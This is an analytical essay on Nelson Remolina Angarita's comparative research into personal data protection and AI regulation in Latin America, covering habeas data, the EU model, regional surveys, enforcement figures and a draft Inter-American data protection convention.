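# Nelson Remolina Angarita's comparative view of AI and data regulation in Latin America

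## Remolina, habeas data and the European model

Nelson Remolina Angarita is a Colombian lawyer who compares how Latin American countries protect personal data and argues that the region needs common rules. He teaches at the Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá. Since the early 2010s he has surveyed the region's constitutions and data laws, co-written a draft Inter-American treaty on personal data and, most recently, drafted clauses on artificial intelligence for a set of model rules that the region's data regulators share. He draws on the legal tradition of habeas data, which Latin American constitutions began to adopt in the 1980s and which lets people see and correct what others keep on file about them. He also draws on that of the European Union, which has a general statute on personal data, independent regulators and, since 2024, a law on AI.

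Remolina studied law at Los Andes, then earned a master's degree at the London School of Economics and a doctorate at the Pontificia Universidad Javeriana in Bogotá. In 2001 he co-founded GECTI, the Los Andes law faculty's research group on the internet, electronic commerce, telecommunications and computing, which he directs. In 2008 he founded an observatory that follows data protection in Colombia. Spain's data protection agency gave him its 2014 prize for research on Ibero-American countries.

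He has also enforced the law he writes about. On 23 October 2018 he became head of personal data protection at the Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio, Colombia's consumer and competition regulator, according to the agency's announcement that day, *Superintendente de Industria y Comercio posesiona a los seis Superintendentes Delegados* (2018). The office is Colombia's data protection authority and supervises both companies and public bodies. He left on 31 March 2022, according to the Universidad de los Andes. Remolina also chaired the network of the region's regulators when they chose Colombia to preside over it for 2021–2022. The Superintendencia credited him then with more than 140 fines in two years, worth over 14 billion Colombian pesos (roughly four million US dollars at the time). He therefore knows from practice where the rules fail, but he is also an interested party, because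 the model rules he now wants to amend belong to the network he once led.

### Habeas data

Suppose a bank in Bogotá refuses a woman a mortgage because her credit file shows a default on a loan she never took out. She first needs access, the power to make the credit bureau show her the file and tell her who reported the loan. Correction obliges the bureau to replace the false statement with a true one, so that the file shows she owes that lender nothing. Updating applies to entries that were once accurate. If the file also lists a credit card debt that she paid off last year, the bureau must add the payment. Deletion removes an entry altogether, which she will want if the loan belongs to a stranger with a similar name.

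Countries differ in which of the four powers they grant and against whom. Article 15 of Colombia's 1991 constitution lets people know, update and correct what public and private bodies hold about them. It does not mention deletion, although the Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio lists all four powers as a constitutional right in its own data policy. Guatemala's 1985 constitution covers only state records, so its text would not cover a private credit bureau's records. Guatemala's Constitutional Court closed that gap in October 2006, as Víctor Bazán (2012) recounts in *El hábeas data, su autonomía respecto del amparo y la tutela*. The court derived a right to control personal data from human dignity and let people enforce it, including against private suppliers of personal information, through the amparo, a general lawsuit to protect constitutional rights.

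Lawyers use "habeas data" for both a right and the court action that enforces it. Brazil's 1988 constitution, the first in Latin America to use the term, applied it to a lawsuit to see and correct files. Its drafters modelled the name on habeas corpus, and both actions are free of charge. The Argentine scholar Oscar Puccinelli keeps to that older sense in *Evolución histórica y análisis de las diversas especies, subespecies, tipos y subtipos*. So does Bazán, who calls the right behind the lawsuit informational self-determination, meaning a person's control over the information that others hold and use about them. Colombians mostly use "habeas data" for the right. In 1995 their Constitutional Court placed informational self-determination at the core of that right and described it as the power to authorise the keeping, use and circulation of one's data.

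Remolina reads more into the Colombian text than a power to inspect files. In April 2011 he filed a brief with the Constitutional Court, *Observaciones constitucionales respecto de la futura ley de protección de datos personales* (Remolina Angarita, 2011), on the bill that became Colombia's general data protection law. There he found three separate rights in Article 15: habeas data, the protection of personal data, and the proper handling of personal data. By the third he meant that nobody may collect, use or pass on data in a way that damages other rights, such as a person's good name, equality or due process. He complained that the bill left out the duties of those who merely use data, such as the bank in the mortgage example, which did not create the false entry but acted on it. A duty of proper handling goes well beyond a lawsuit about one file because it applies before anyone has complained,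 and in that respect it resembles the European approach.

The right and the lawsuit both differ from privacy, which keeps others out of a person's home, letters and family life. The woman's problem is that strangers believe something untrue about her, not that a secret has been exposed, since the loan never existed. A neighbour who opens her post, on the other hand, invades her privacy without keeping any file.

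Habeas data is only partly Latin American in origin. Puccinelli traces the constitutional right to see one's file to Portugal and Spain in the 1970s. He quotes the Brazilian jurist Dalmo de Abreu Dallari, who derived Brazil's clause from the Portuguese constitution of 1976. In both countries the drafters wanted to open the archives of a dictatorship's political police. Latin American drafters added a dedicated lawsuit to enforce this right.

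### The European model

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, proclaimed in December 2000, puts privacy and data protection in separate articles. Article 7 protects private and family life, the home and communications. Article 8 gives everyone a right to the protection of their personal data. It requires that data be handled fairly, for specific purposes, and with consent or another legal basis, and it lets people access and correct their data. Its last paragraph requires an independent authority to oversee compliance with these rules. In his 2026 report for the Ibero-American General Secretariat, *Actualización de los estándares de protección de datos de la Red Iberoamericana*, Remolina Angarita treats this separation as proof that data protection is a distinct right rather than part of privacy.

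He is wrong, however, to write that the Charter binds Andorra as well as Spain and Portugal, and that Article 8 therefore forms part of all three constitutions. Andorra is not a member of the EU, and since 2010 the European Commission has listed it among the non-member countries whose data protection it considers adequate. The Charter does bind Spain and Portugal, but only when they apply EU law, and it then takes precedence without becoming part of their constitutions. Only two of the 22 states that the General Secretariat serves therefore have to follow the European model, while the other 20 can choose whether to follow it.

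The model requires a general law and a regulator as well as the right. With habeas data alone, the woman in Bogotá has to discover the entry, work out who holds it and go to court, and if she wins, the bureau has to correct only her file. A general law obliges the bureau to keep every file accurate from the start, and a regulator can inspect the bureau without waiting for her to complain. Colombia has had both since its law of 2012, so today she could complain to Remolina's former office instead of suing.

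The EU's general data protection law is the GDPR, in force since 2016 and applied since May 2018. It covers nearly all handling of personal data by companies and public bodies, except in policing and national security. An organisation needs one of six legal grounds, such as consent, a contract or a legal duty, to use a person's data. It may collect only what its purpose requires, must keep the data accurate, and must be able to prove that it complies. People can demand access, correction and erasure, object to certain uses, and move their data to another provider. With some exceptions, they can also refuse fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. Each member state has an independent authority that can order an organisation to stop using data and can fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

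The AI Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024, works more like product safety law. It sorts AI systems by risk, whether or not they use personal data. It bans a few practices, including social scoring and the mass scraping of face images to build recognition databases. High-risk systems may be sold if their makers control the risks, check the training data, keep logs and allow for human oversight. Credit-scoring software for individuals counts as high-risk. A European bank that used it on a mortgage application would first have to assess the effect on fundamental rights, and a rejected applicant could ask what part the system had played. A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 at the earliest. Chatbots and general-purpose models carry separate, mostly lighter obligations. Of these provisions, Remolina Angarita discusses the bans, the impact assessment and the right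 to an explanation in the 2026 report.

### The judgment of 18 October 2023

Latin America has no equivalent of Article 8. The closest thing comes from the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which applies the American Convention on Human Rights. That 1969 treaty does not mention personal data, but the Court filled this gap in a case about Colombian intelligence agents (Series C No. 506).

The applicants belonged to CAJAR, a collective of human rights lawyers. According to the Court's official summary, *Caso Miembros de la Corporación Colectivo de Abogados "José Alvear Restrepo"* (2023), the armed forces, the police and the DAS, a Colombian intelligence agency since dissolved, kept files on them from the 1990s. Between 2003 and 2005 a secret DAS unit tapped their telephones, photographed their homes and wrote psychological profiles of them. State agents passed personal information to paramilitary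 groups, and some of the lawyers fled the country. The collective asked several authorities to give it access to the files and to purge them. The authorities refused, gave unsatisfactory answers or did not reply. Some of the lawyers saw some documents during official inquiries but had no effective way to have the contents updated, corrected or deleted.

The judges decided the case on that last point, holding that informational self-determination is an autonomous human right and that Colombia had violated it. They derived the right from Articles 11 (honour and private life), 13 (expression and access to information) and 25 (judicial protection) of the Convention. They ordered Colombia to purge the DAS archives in a way that lets the victims see and correct their data, and to adopt rules that let people access intelligence files and control their data in them. The Court did not notify the parties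 until 18 March 2024 (Corte Interamericana de Derechos Humanos, 2024), so some accounts date the ruling to that year.

Remolina calls the judgment iconic because it places duties on states and opens the way for international courts to enforce the right. He puts most weight on paragraph 599, which requires procedures to be adequate, quick, free and effective, so a statute that nobody can use in practice would not be enough. In their blog post *In a Landmark Judgment*, Mendoza Iserte and Remolina Angarita compare the judgment with the German Constitutional Court's 1983 census ruling, which made informational self-determination a constitutional right in Germany. The German judges worried that computers could store personal data indefinitely, combine them with other databases and retrieve them in seconds. They also held that nobody has absolute control over their data, and that the public interest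 can justify limits based on law.

The enthusiasm is fair, but the ruling gives Remolina less support than he might like on two points. Paragraph 588 extends the right to privately held databases, but the judges immediately add that they will not examine the matter because the case concerned the state. The woman with the false loan can cite that sentence, though it did not affect the outcome. Paragraph 599 accepts a procedure before either the authority that holds the data or another competent body, whereas Article 8 of the EU Charter requires an independent authority. Remolina and Mendoza Iserte, then a senior official at Mexico's data protection authority, therefore go beyond the ruling when they recommend independent regulators with money and the power to punish. They also concede that the Court cannot enforce its judgments as a national court would and has to rely on diplomatic pressure,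 reputation and states' willingness to change their laws.

### The Ibero-American Network and its standards

Remolina turns to the Ibero-American Data Protection Network for the detail that a judgment cannot supply. Data regulators from Latin America, Spain, Portugal and Andorra use the network to exchange experience and coordinate investigations. It dates from 2003, and around the time of Remolina's presidency it had 34 member and observer bodies, including 16 data protection authorities, according to the Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio. The observers included the Organization of American States and the European Data Protection Supervisor.

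In 2017, a year after the EU adopted the GDPR, the Network approved its standards, which are in effect a model data protection law. They set out definitions, principles, individual rights, duties for organisations and conditions for sending data abroad. The standards clearly resemble the GDPR, and both define personal data as any information about an identified or identifiable natural person. They differ on sensitive data, which needs extra protection. The GDPR has a closed list, which includes health, religion, ethnic origin and political opinions. The standards give a similar list only as examples, and count as sensitive any data whose misuse could lead to discrimination or serious risk. A lawyer could at least argue that a record of bad debts is sensitive under the standards, but the GDPR's closed list rules out that argument.

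The standards do not bind any state, because the network of regulators that issued them cannot legislate. A parliament may adopt all of the text, part of it or none, and a claimant in Bogotá could not win a case on the standards alone. Remolina Angarita accurately describes them as a common reference for the member countries. He has also helped to draft a treaty, which would bind the states that ratified it.

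## What his surveys of constitutions and data laws found

Before proposing common rules, Remolina surveyed the constitutions and data laws that Latin American countries already had. His first survey covered 1985 to 2012, and his second, for the 2026 report, covered the law as of 31 December 2024. Between the two surveys, the share of countries with a general data protection law rose from under half to about three quarters, while constitutions changed much less.

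### The count for 1985–2012

Remolina Angarita's *Latin America and protection of personal data* covered 20 countries, including Cuba, Haiti and the Dominican Republic. Fourteen of them (70%) had a constitutional clause that dealt explicitly with personal data. His other constitutional percentages are shares of those 14 countries, so they are higher than shares of all 20 would be. All 14 clauses let people see their data, 12 (85.71%) let them demand correction, and nine (64.28%) let them demand deletion. Eight (57.14%, or 40% of all 20 countries) mentioned habeas data by name.

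Few constitutions went beyond giving people these powers over their own data. Panama's constitution required consent and a specific purpose before anyone collected personal data. The Dominican Republic's 2010 constitution was the only one with a basic set of principles for handling data, such as quality, security and purpose. Remolina also wrote that only Panama and Mexico explicitly established a right to data protection, but he missed Ecuador, whose 2008 constitution names that right, as the annex to his 2026 report shows.

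Every country had rules for particular kinds of records, such as medical files and the census, but only eight (40%) had a general law. Going by the dates in the 2026 report, these were Chile (1999), Argentina (2000), Uruguay (2008), Mexico (2010), Costa Rica and Peru (2011), and Nicaragua and Colombia (2012). All eight regulated sending data abroad, but only one dealt with companies that collect data from abroad. Remolina later wrote a book about this gap.

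Remolina Angarita judged EU law to be the strongest influence on this legislation. His survey states this without arguing for it, but Sanz Salguero (2025) agrees in *Derecho fundamental a la protección de los datos personales en América Latina*, finding the influence of the EU's 1995 directive, the GDPR's predecessor, in the laws of Argentina, Uruguay, Peru, Colombia and Mexico. Trade gave legislators a reason to follow Europe, because data can move freely from the EU only to countries whose protection it considers adequate. But copying European law did not guarantee this recognition, and in 2025 Sanz Salguero could name only Argentina and Uruguay as countries that had obtained it.

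### Why 70% and 82% are not comparable

In the 2026 report, Remolina Angarita found constitutional provisions on personal data in 82% of the 22 states that the General Secretariat serves. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 70%, because the new sample adds Spain, Portugal and Andorra and drops Haiti, which had no such provision.

His chronology shows that the constitutions changed little. Guatemala came first in 1985, followed by Nicaragua in 1987 and Brazil in 1988. Colombia, Paraguay, Peru, Argentina, Ecuador and Venezuela followed in the 1990s. Panama, Honduras, Bolivia, Mexico and the Dominican Republic, added between 2000 and 2010, complete the 14 in the first survey. Only Chile (2018) and Cuba (2019) have joined since. Brazil amended its constitution in 2022, but it was already on the list.

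The 82% figure corresponds to 18 of 22 countries, but his annex implies 19, since it marks only Costa Rica, El Salvador and Uruguay as having no provision. The extra country is probably Andorra, for which he cites only the EU Charter, which does not bind it. Excluding Andorra gives 18, so the percentage is right and the error is in the annex.

The count of general laws has a similar problem. The report gives 18 countries out of 22 and names Bolivia, Guatemala, Honduras and Venezuela as the four without one. Yet the annex says that Paraguay had no general law either, only rules for particular sectors, including a 2020 law on credit data. That makes 17. A fair comparison uses the same 19 Latin American countries at both dates and leaves Paraguay out of the laws:

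| Count | Constitutional provision | General law |
|---|---|---|
| Remolina, end of 2012 (20 countries) | 14 (70%) | 8 (40%) |
| Remolina, end of 2024 (22 countries) | 18 (82%) | 18 (82%) |
| Recount, 19 Latin American countries, end of 2012 | 14 (74%) | 8 (42%) |
| Recount, same 19 countries, end of 2024 | 16 (84%) | 14 (74%) |

The change of sample has little effect on the result for constitutions, where the rise is about ten percentage points instead of twelve. It has more effect on the result for general data laws. Among the 19 Latin American countries, the share with such a law rose from 42% to 74%, rather than from 40% to 82%. This is still a large change in twelve years, and it happened because the Dominican Republic, Brazil, Panama, Ecuador, Cuba and El Salvador all passed laws between 2013 and 2024. Remolina considers coordination among the 22 countries viable only if all of them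 pass general laws, update existing rules and strengthen cooperation between their authorities. At the end of 2024, five of the 19 Latin American countries still had no general law.

### What counts as constitutional protection

Remolina found that 82% of the 22 constitutions mention data protection in some form, but only 45% contain a right to the protection of personal data or personal information. The rest of the 82% address the subject more narrowly, for example as a right to see the information that public bodies hold.

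Petry and Hupffer (2025), in *Direito à proteção de dados pessoais*, studied the same 20 countries as Remolina's first survey. They searched each constitution for the phrase "data protection" and, where they did not find it, for words meaning privacy. They concluded that nine constitutions expressly guarantee the right to data protection and 11 do not. Nine is too low, because for Panama they quote an article on private letters and overlook Article 42, which Sanz Salguero lists as an explicit guarantee. They also accept Venezuela's clause on access, correction and destruction but reject Guatemala's on access and correction, so the two groups are not clearly separated. Their total of 14 data laws matches the recount above only by coincidence, because they include Paraguay's credit-data law and wrote too early to include El Salvador's 2024 law.

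Sanz Salguero doubts that a constitution's wording determines whether a country has a right to data protection. He calls the region's protection asymmetric and sorts constitutions into those that name the right, those that provide for habeas data, and those that protect only privacy, with some countries in two groups. He argues that the right nevertheless exists throughout the region, because most Latin American constitutions have an "open clause" that lets courts recognise fundamental rights the text does not list. Cuba, Chile, Mexico and Panama are his exceptions.

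Uruguay is good evidence for Remolina's view. It has no constitutional provision on personal data, so it counts against the region in his survey. But its 2008 data protection law declares data protection a right inherent in the human person and ties it to the constitution's open clause, and the European Commission found the country's protection adequate in 2012. Venezuela has a detailed constitutional clause but no general law to carry it out, so a person disputing a credit file would be better off in Uruguay.

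### Nine international documents

Remolina also wanted to know how the region's law compares with international models. He chose nine documents:

- the UN guidelines of 1990
- the 2004 privacy framework of APEC, a forum of Pacific Rim economies
- the 2009 Madrid resolution of data protection authorities
- the OECD guidelines as revised in 2013
- the GDPR
- the Ibero-American standards
- the Council of Europe's updated data protection convention of 2018
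- the principles that the Organization of American States approved in 2021
- a 2023 resolution of the Global Privacy Assembly, the worldwide body of data protection authorities

He then drew up five checklists, which cover 13 principles, seven rights, five proactive measures, seven legal routes for sending data abroad and seven features of a data protection authority. The proactive measures include impact assessments and privacy by design, which means building protection into a system from the start. A document's score on a checklist is the share of items it expressly mentions. The Council of Europe's convention, for example, mentions five of the seven rights and so scores 71% on that checklist.

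The GDPR and the Ibero-American standards are the only documents that score 100% on rights, proactive measures, transfer routes and authorities. The standards score 92% on principles and the GDPR scores 85%. The standards therefore include 38 of the 39 items across all five checklists, and the GDPR includes 37. Remolina concludes that the standards are sound on these subjects and mainly need additions on AI, neurotechnology and children.

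The scores are a reasonable guide to what each text contains, but they cannot show which text protects people better. A model law that no state has to follow scores slightly higher than a binding regulation that carries heavy fines.

The choice of items also favours the European model. The checklists include data portability and binding corporate rules (internal rules for moving data between a multinational's companies), which a UN text from 1990 could hardly have mentioned. They omit habeas data, and the list of rights has no separate entry for a quick court action or for updating, which nine constitutions granted in Remolina's first survey. A country could have the best habeas data lawsuit in the region and gain nothing for it, so Remolina is mostly measuring how closely a text resembles the GDPR.

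### How the national laws score

Remolina applied similar checklists to the 22 countries, with ten principles instead of 13 and eight rights instead of seven. Overall scores for documents and countries are therefore not comparable, but single items are:

| Item expressly mentioned | International documents (9) | Countries (22) |
|---|---|---|
| Right concerning automated decisions | 56% | 59% |
| Privacy by design | 67% | 27% |
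| Authority with powers to investigate and punish | 78% | 68% |
| Independent authority | 89% | 36% |
| Authority with enough staff and resources | 56% | 27% |
| Every authority criterion | 22% | 13.63% |

Remolina's surveys found that national legislators have been more willing to give people rights and regulators powers than to make those regulators independent or fund them. A right to contest an automated loan refusal is of little use if the office that hears the complaint has no staff, or answers to a minister who would rather not act against the bank.

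Remolina calculates his country percentages from all 22 countries, including four that he says have no general data law, so no item can score above 82%. Among the 18 that he says have one, 72% give a right concerning automated decisions, 44% call the authority independent and 33% require privacy by design. These percentages are higher than his, but their order is the same.

Only three countries meet every authority criterion. Two are presumably Spain and Portugal, because the GDPR applies directly in both and receives full marks. If so, at most one Latin American country meets them all.

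Two weaknesses affect all these figures. Remolina gives every item the same weight, so a law gains as much from mentioning self-regulation as from creating an impact assessment. He also records whether a law mentions something, not how much it grants, so a law that lets people refuse a fully automated decision gets the same mark as one that only lets them ask for a review. He acknowledges that names and scope differ between countries, but replies that the main messages usually coincide. This is convincing for a right such as access, which means much the same everywhere, but less so for automated decisions, where the exceptions can cancel the right.

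### Enforcement

None of these scores measures compliance with the law. In a separate annex, Remolina says that no mechanism or set of indicators exists for measuring how well data protection works in the 22 countries. Some authorities publish no annual report, and the reports that do exist cover different things. He therefore looks at fines as one possible measure.

Spain's authority imposed 357 sanctions in 2023, worth more than €16 million. Colombia's imposed 93, worth 4.93 billion pesos (about 1.1 million US dollars). More than a quarter of that came from one fine on the telephone company Comcel, which had used personal data without permission in a rewards programme. Colombia has slightly more people than Spain, yet the Spanish fines were worth roughly fifteen times as much. Colombian law caps a fine at 2,000 monthly minimum wages, which explains part of the difference. The Colombian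 authority also issued 2,508 administrative orders that year, which a comparison of fines leaves out.

Remolina names Colombia, Brazil, Mexico and Peru as the region's emerging leaders. He singles out Colombia for investigating Facebook, Uber, TikTok, WhatsApp, Google and Zoom, and writes that Brazil followed its example. He ran the Colombian office during several of those cases, but the biographical note in the 2026 report does not mention the post. The praise may be deserved, but he does not compare the number or results of such investigations in each country, so readers must rely on his judgment, and he has a stake in the ranking.

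Colombia also complicates his emphasis on independence. Its data protection authority is part of a regulator attached to the Ministry of Commerce, and the president appoints the regulator's head. If Remolina is right that this office leads the region, an authority does not need formal independence to act against large companies. Independence may matter more when the authority is investigating the government.

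Remolina warns that sanctions alone do not prove that a system is effective, since it also matters whether fines are proportionate, consistent and paid. By his figures, Peru imposed more than 7.6 million soles in fines in 2023 but collected only about 2.8 million, partly because of early-payment discounts and court challenges. Ireland accounts for €2.8 billion of the roughly €4.2 billion in GDPR fines, according to a 2024 European Commission report that he cites. Many large technology companies have their European headquarters there, so the total is weak evidence of how well Irish people's data are protected.

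A regulator can also succeed without fining anyone. In 2024 Brazil's authority ordered Meta to stop using personal data to train generative AI and threatened to fine it 50,000 reais for each day it didn't comply. Meta suspended its generative AI tools in the country. Remolina's summary describes the daily fines as if Brazil had imposed them, but his entry on Brazil makes clear that they would apply only if Meta refused to comply.

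He found no public information on enforcement for eight of the 22 countries, although four of them (Cuba, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador and Nicaragua) have general data laws. He suggests that the lack of information could indicate weak enforcement or weak rules, which is plausible but unproven. Other entries in his annex are off topic. The one on El Salvador reports fines for anticompetitive practices and then describes data breaches in Ecuador. The annex is useful as a collection of examples, but it cannot support a regional ranking.

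### Changes since the end of 2024

Paraguay passed a general data protection law in late 2025, raising the Latin American total to 15 of 19 countries. Remolina's figure of 18 countries out of 22, which was wrong when he gave it, is now correct.

Chile is harder to assess by counting statutes because its general law, which dates from 1999, provided for no supervisory authority or administrative sanctions, according to Advantage Austria's *Ley 21.719 Proteccion de Datos Personales* (2026), a briefing from Austria's trade promotion agency. The replacement, which Chile published on 13 December 2024, follows the GDPR closely and creates an authority. According to ANCI's *Los avances que traerá la nueva Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2025), a leaflet from the country's cybersecurity agency, the new law allows fines of up to 20,000 UTM, a Chilean tax unit. That maximum is roughly 1.5 million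 US dollars.

Remolina's annex lists Chile's new data protection law among the rules in force, but it has yet to take effect. It was due to do so on 1 December 2026. In May the Senate rejected the nominees for the new authority's council, and in November Congress approved a delay until 15 October 2027, according to 24 Horas' *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen* (2026). When a Senate committee backed the postponement bill in October, the plan was to leave the law's duties unchanged and enlarge the council from three members to five, according to Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026). The government expects the authority to explain, before the new date, how it will apply the law, El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026) reports. Until then, Chileans have no data protection authority to complain to about errors such as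 a false loan on file.

A Mexican constitutional reform of 20 December 2024 provided for the abolition of INAI, the independent authority where Remolina's co-author Mendoza Iserte had worked. In March 2025, new legislation transferred INAI's data protection powers to a federal ministry, the Secretaría Anticorrupción y Buen Gobierno. Remolina's annex lists the reform, but the 2026 report, which appeared more than a year after INAI was dissolved, still counts Mexico among the region's leaders in enforcement because of INAI's fines. Mexico keeps its constitutional right to data protection and its general laws, so losing INAI would not change either of Remolina's headline percentages.

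## Data collected from abroad and the proposed Inter-American convention

Most of the general data laws in Remolina's first survey regulated sending data abroad, known as international transfer, but not collecting it from abroad. If a bank in Bogotá hires a contractor in the United States to process its customer records, Colombian law can require the bank to obtain guarantees from the contractor before sending the data, because the bank is in Colombia and decides to send it. If the records leak, customers can hold the bank in Bogotá responsible.

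If one of those customers describes her debts and her health to a chatbot run by a US company with no office in Colombia, her data end up in the same country as the bank's records, but no organisation in Colombia exported them. Transfer rules bind whoever sends other people's data abroad, and she sent only her own, so there is no Colombian exporter to demand guarantees from the company. Remolina calls this international collection, the subject of his prizewinning study *Recolección internacional de datos personales* (2015).

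Colombia's 2012 law covers data handled on Colombian territory, and it applies to a company established elsewhere only where international rules or treaties make Colombian law apply. A regulator can still argue that a foreign company collects data in Colombia when a customer there types it in, and the company can reply that it handles everything on servers abroad.

### Which law governs the foreign company

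Under Article 3(2) of the GDPR, a company with no establishment in the EU must still comply with the regulation if it offers goods or services to people there, even for free, or monitors their behaviour there. Most such companies must also appoint a representative in the EU.

It is easier to apply data protection law to a foreign company than to enforce it. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI, which then had no EU office, to stop handling Italian users' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy, but it wanted Italian customers and restored the service four weeks later, after giving users more information and a way to object to the use of their data for training. Clearview AI, a US facial recognition company, had little to lose in France. The French authority fined it €20 million in 2022 and another €5.2 million in 2023 for ignoring the original order.

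Remolina proposes adding a chapter with a single article to the Ibero-American standards. It would require states to take "appropriate, useful and timely" measures to protect people whose data a company collects from abroad without having an establishment in their country. States would also have to cooperate with each other, with data protection authorities and with the people affected. The company's absence should not lead to impunity. The article places all these duties on states and does not specify whether Colombian law governs the chatbot company. A state could comply by passing its own version of Article 3(2), or claim to comply by publishing advice to users.

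The Ibero-American Network (RIPD, in Spanish) approved revised standards on 26 May 2026 without this chapter. Article 5 of its *Estándares de Protección de Datos de los Estados Iberoamericanos* (2026) reduces the effect of the omission by recommending that national laws cover foreign companies on almost the same two grounds as the GDPR. It also covers companies that use equipment in the region, unless the data only pass through it. Remolina had proposed no change to Article 5, which helps the chatbot user more than his chapter would. The introduction to the standards also states that a company's physical absence should not prevent effective protection. The main loss is the duty to cooperate, because the revised text provides only that states "may" set up ways to cooperate.

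*Propuesta de actualización de la resolución 45/95 de la Asamblea General*, a July 2024 report to the UN General Assembly, proposed updating the UN's 1990 guidelines on computerised personal files. Brian Nougrères, then the UN's special rapporteur on privacy, wrote it with help from a team that included Remolina Angarita. The new topics include international collection, impact assessments and explanations of automated decisions. Remolina Angarita quotes a passage that describes collection from abroad as the most common way of gathering data from people around the world. That is plausible given the size of search engines and social networks, but the passage gives no figures.

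Remolina attributes this position to the UN, but Brian Nougrères proposed it as a special rapporteur, an independent expert whose proposals become UN policy only if member states adopt them. She also co-wrote the Inter-American convention, whose article on collection is nearly identical to Remolina's chapter. The three texts therefore show that a small group has persistently promoted the idea, but they are weak evidence that anyone else has accepted it.

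### The draft convention

Remolina and Brian Nougrères, who is Uruguayan, wrote the convention with Luca Belli of the Fundação Getulio Vargas in Rio de Janeiro, Jonathan Mendoza Iserte of Mexico and Pablo Palazzi of the Universidad de San Andrés in Argentina. They presented drafts at a conference in Rio in 2023 and 2024 and published the text in late 2024. It has 46 articles. Much of it comes from the 2017 Ibero-American standards, and the definition of an exporter still refers to "these Standards".

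The drafters also borrowed from national laws. Article 14 bans the handling of partial, incomplete or misleading data, in words taken from Colombia's 2012 law. The drafters took from Brazil's law a right to ask for a review of automated decisions, including those that define a person's credit profile. If software refused the woman with the false loan a mortgage, she could demand to know the criteria, subject to trade secrets. She could not insist on a human reviewer, because states need only provide for one "as far as possible".

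Data could move more easily between member states because compliance with the convention would count as a guarantee of sufficient protection. For collection from abroad, the draft combines Remolina's article with a rule on territorial scope like the one in the standards. It covers the chatbot company and also obliges states to cooperate, while neither his chapter nor the revised standards does both. The convention would also help in Colombia, because the 2012 law applies to foreign companies when a treaty provides for it.

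A drafting error could undo some of this. Article 3 applies the convention to natural persons, authorities and public bodies, but omits private companies, which the equivalent article of the standards includes. The omission is presumably accidental, because the definition of a data controller does mention companies, but a chatbot company's lawyers would still cite it to argue that the convention does not apply to their client.

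Each member state would need at least one fully autonomous data protection authority with adequate staff and funds, free from outside influence and instructions. These authorities would together form an Inter-American Commission for the Protection of Personal Data. Its members would serve without pay, and one national authority would run its secretariat for two years at a time. The commission would issue guidance, report each year on the region and give opinions on what the convention means. Any person or group could send it a complaint against a member state. The draft has no provision that makes the commission's findings binding on the state or requires an authority to stand aside when the complaint concerns its own country.

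### A bloc of 34 countries

The drafters first argue that a treaty would create a bloc of 34 Latin American countries with 660 million people, which could negotiate adequacy together. The number of countries is wrong, since Remolina's first survey covered 20 Latin American countries and adding the rest of the Caribbean gives 33 sovereign states. The figure may come from the Organization of American States, which for decades had 34 active members because Cuba did not take part. But that total includes the United States and Canada, whose people are not among the 660 million. The draft is open to all 35 states of the Americas, and any other state may accede later.

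Even a bloc of the right size could not obtain a joint adequacy decision, because the GDPR has no procedure for assessing a group of countries. The European Commission can assess only a country, a territory or sector within it, or an international organisation. The revised standards follow the same approach, and RIPD lists what an authority should examine: the rule of law, state access to data, a working regulator, enforceable rights and international commitments. A treaty helps directly with international commitments, but it would not make Venezuela's courts independent or restore the regulator Mexico abolished. The Commission assessed Argentina and Uruguay separately, and in September 2025 it began a separate procedure for Brazil.

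The bloc would be more useful against companies. A chatbot provider might leave Honduras to avoid complying with an order, but it would hesitate to leave a market of several hundred million people. Brazil's order against Meta suggests that one large country can already exert this pressure. Smaller countries would gain more from acting together, as long as their authorities issued the same order.

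### Countries without laws

The drafters also expect the treaty to bring common rules to countries that have none. Courts in much of Latin America can apply ratified human rights treaties directly, so this could be faster than waiting for a statute. If Guatemala ratified the convention, a Guatemalan with a false loan on file could invoke it before the country had a general data protection law. However, a court could not create the regulator, and parliament would still have to fund it.

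The treaty would bind only countries that ratified it. Governments that have passed no data law despite having a model since 2017 may be reluctant to join a treaty that requires an independent regulator. The draft forbids reservations, so a state could not accept the rights but opt out of the regulator. That could deter even Colombia, whose data authority is part of a body attached to a ministry, and Mexico, which has just moved its data authority's powers into a ministry.

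Inter-American treaties have had mixed success. The 1994 Belém do Pará convention on violence against women, which the drafters cite as a model, has 32 parties. A 2013 convention against discrimination did not get the two ratifications it needed to enter into force until 2020. The data convention would need only one, which avoids a long wait but could leave a single member with no other party to cooperate with.

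In an annex on feasibility, Remolina Angarita is more cautious than the case for the treaty suggests. His first condition for coordination, a general data law in every country, is one of the things the treaty is supposed to bring about. He does not make ratification a condition. Instead, he lists the convention with the GDPR and the UN proposal among recent documents that legislators should consult when they update their laws. This use is more realistic, since a parliament can copy the convention's article on foreign companies without waiting for its neighbours.

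### Cooperation and the ChatGPT case

The drafters also expect the convention to let data protection authorities work together under formal rules. They acknowledge that authorities already cooperate informally, citing the OpenAI cases. On 8 May 2023, about five weeks after Italy's order, the Ibero-American Network announced coordinated action on ChatGPT. Its concerns, according to DataGuidance's *International* (2023), included OpenAI's legal grounds for using data, unauthorised transfers to third parties, weak age controls and security. The Network said it would monitor the service and advised people to read the privacy policy before entering personal data.

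The Network does not appear to have published a joint decision since. Digital Policy Alert's *Announced Ibero-American Network coordinated action in investigation into ChatGPT data processing practices* still lists the action as "under deliberation". National authorities may have achieved something on their own, but the joint investigation compares poorly with Italy's, which led OpenAI to change ChatGPT within a month. The Italian authority had a law that clearly covered OpenAI and the power to issue an order. The Network cannot issue orders, and its members had to rely on national laws of varying reach.

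A treaty could help by giving each authority similar powers over foreign companies. The draft does much less for joint investigations. It directs states to cooperate and the commission to facilitate communication, but sets no procedure for sharing evidence, dividing work or answering another authority's request. The non-binding standards are more specific, since they mention referring complaints and helping with investigations.

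### The Inter-American Court

The drafters also argue that the treaty "could" entrust the Inter-American Court of Human Rights with binding interpretations that states' laws would have to follow, but no article of the published draft gives the Court a role. The Belém do Pará convention lets states ask the Court for advisory opinions and sends individual complaints to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which can take cases to the Court. The data convention has similar clauses but sends both requests for opinions and complaints to its own new commission. The drafters' final argument is for an advisory body that issues non-binding guidance, a role the new commission would fill.

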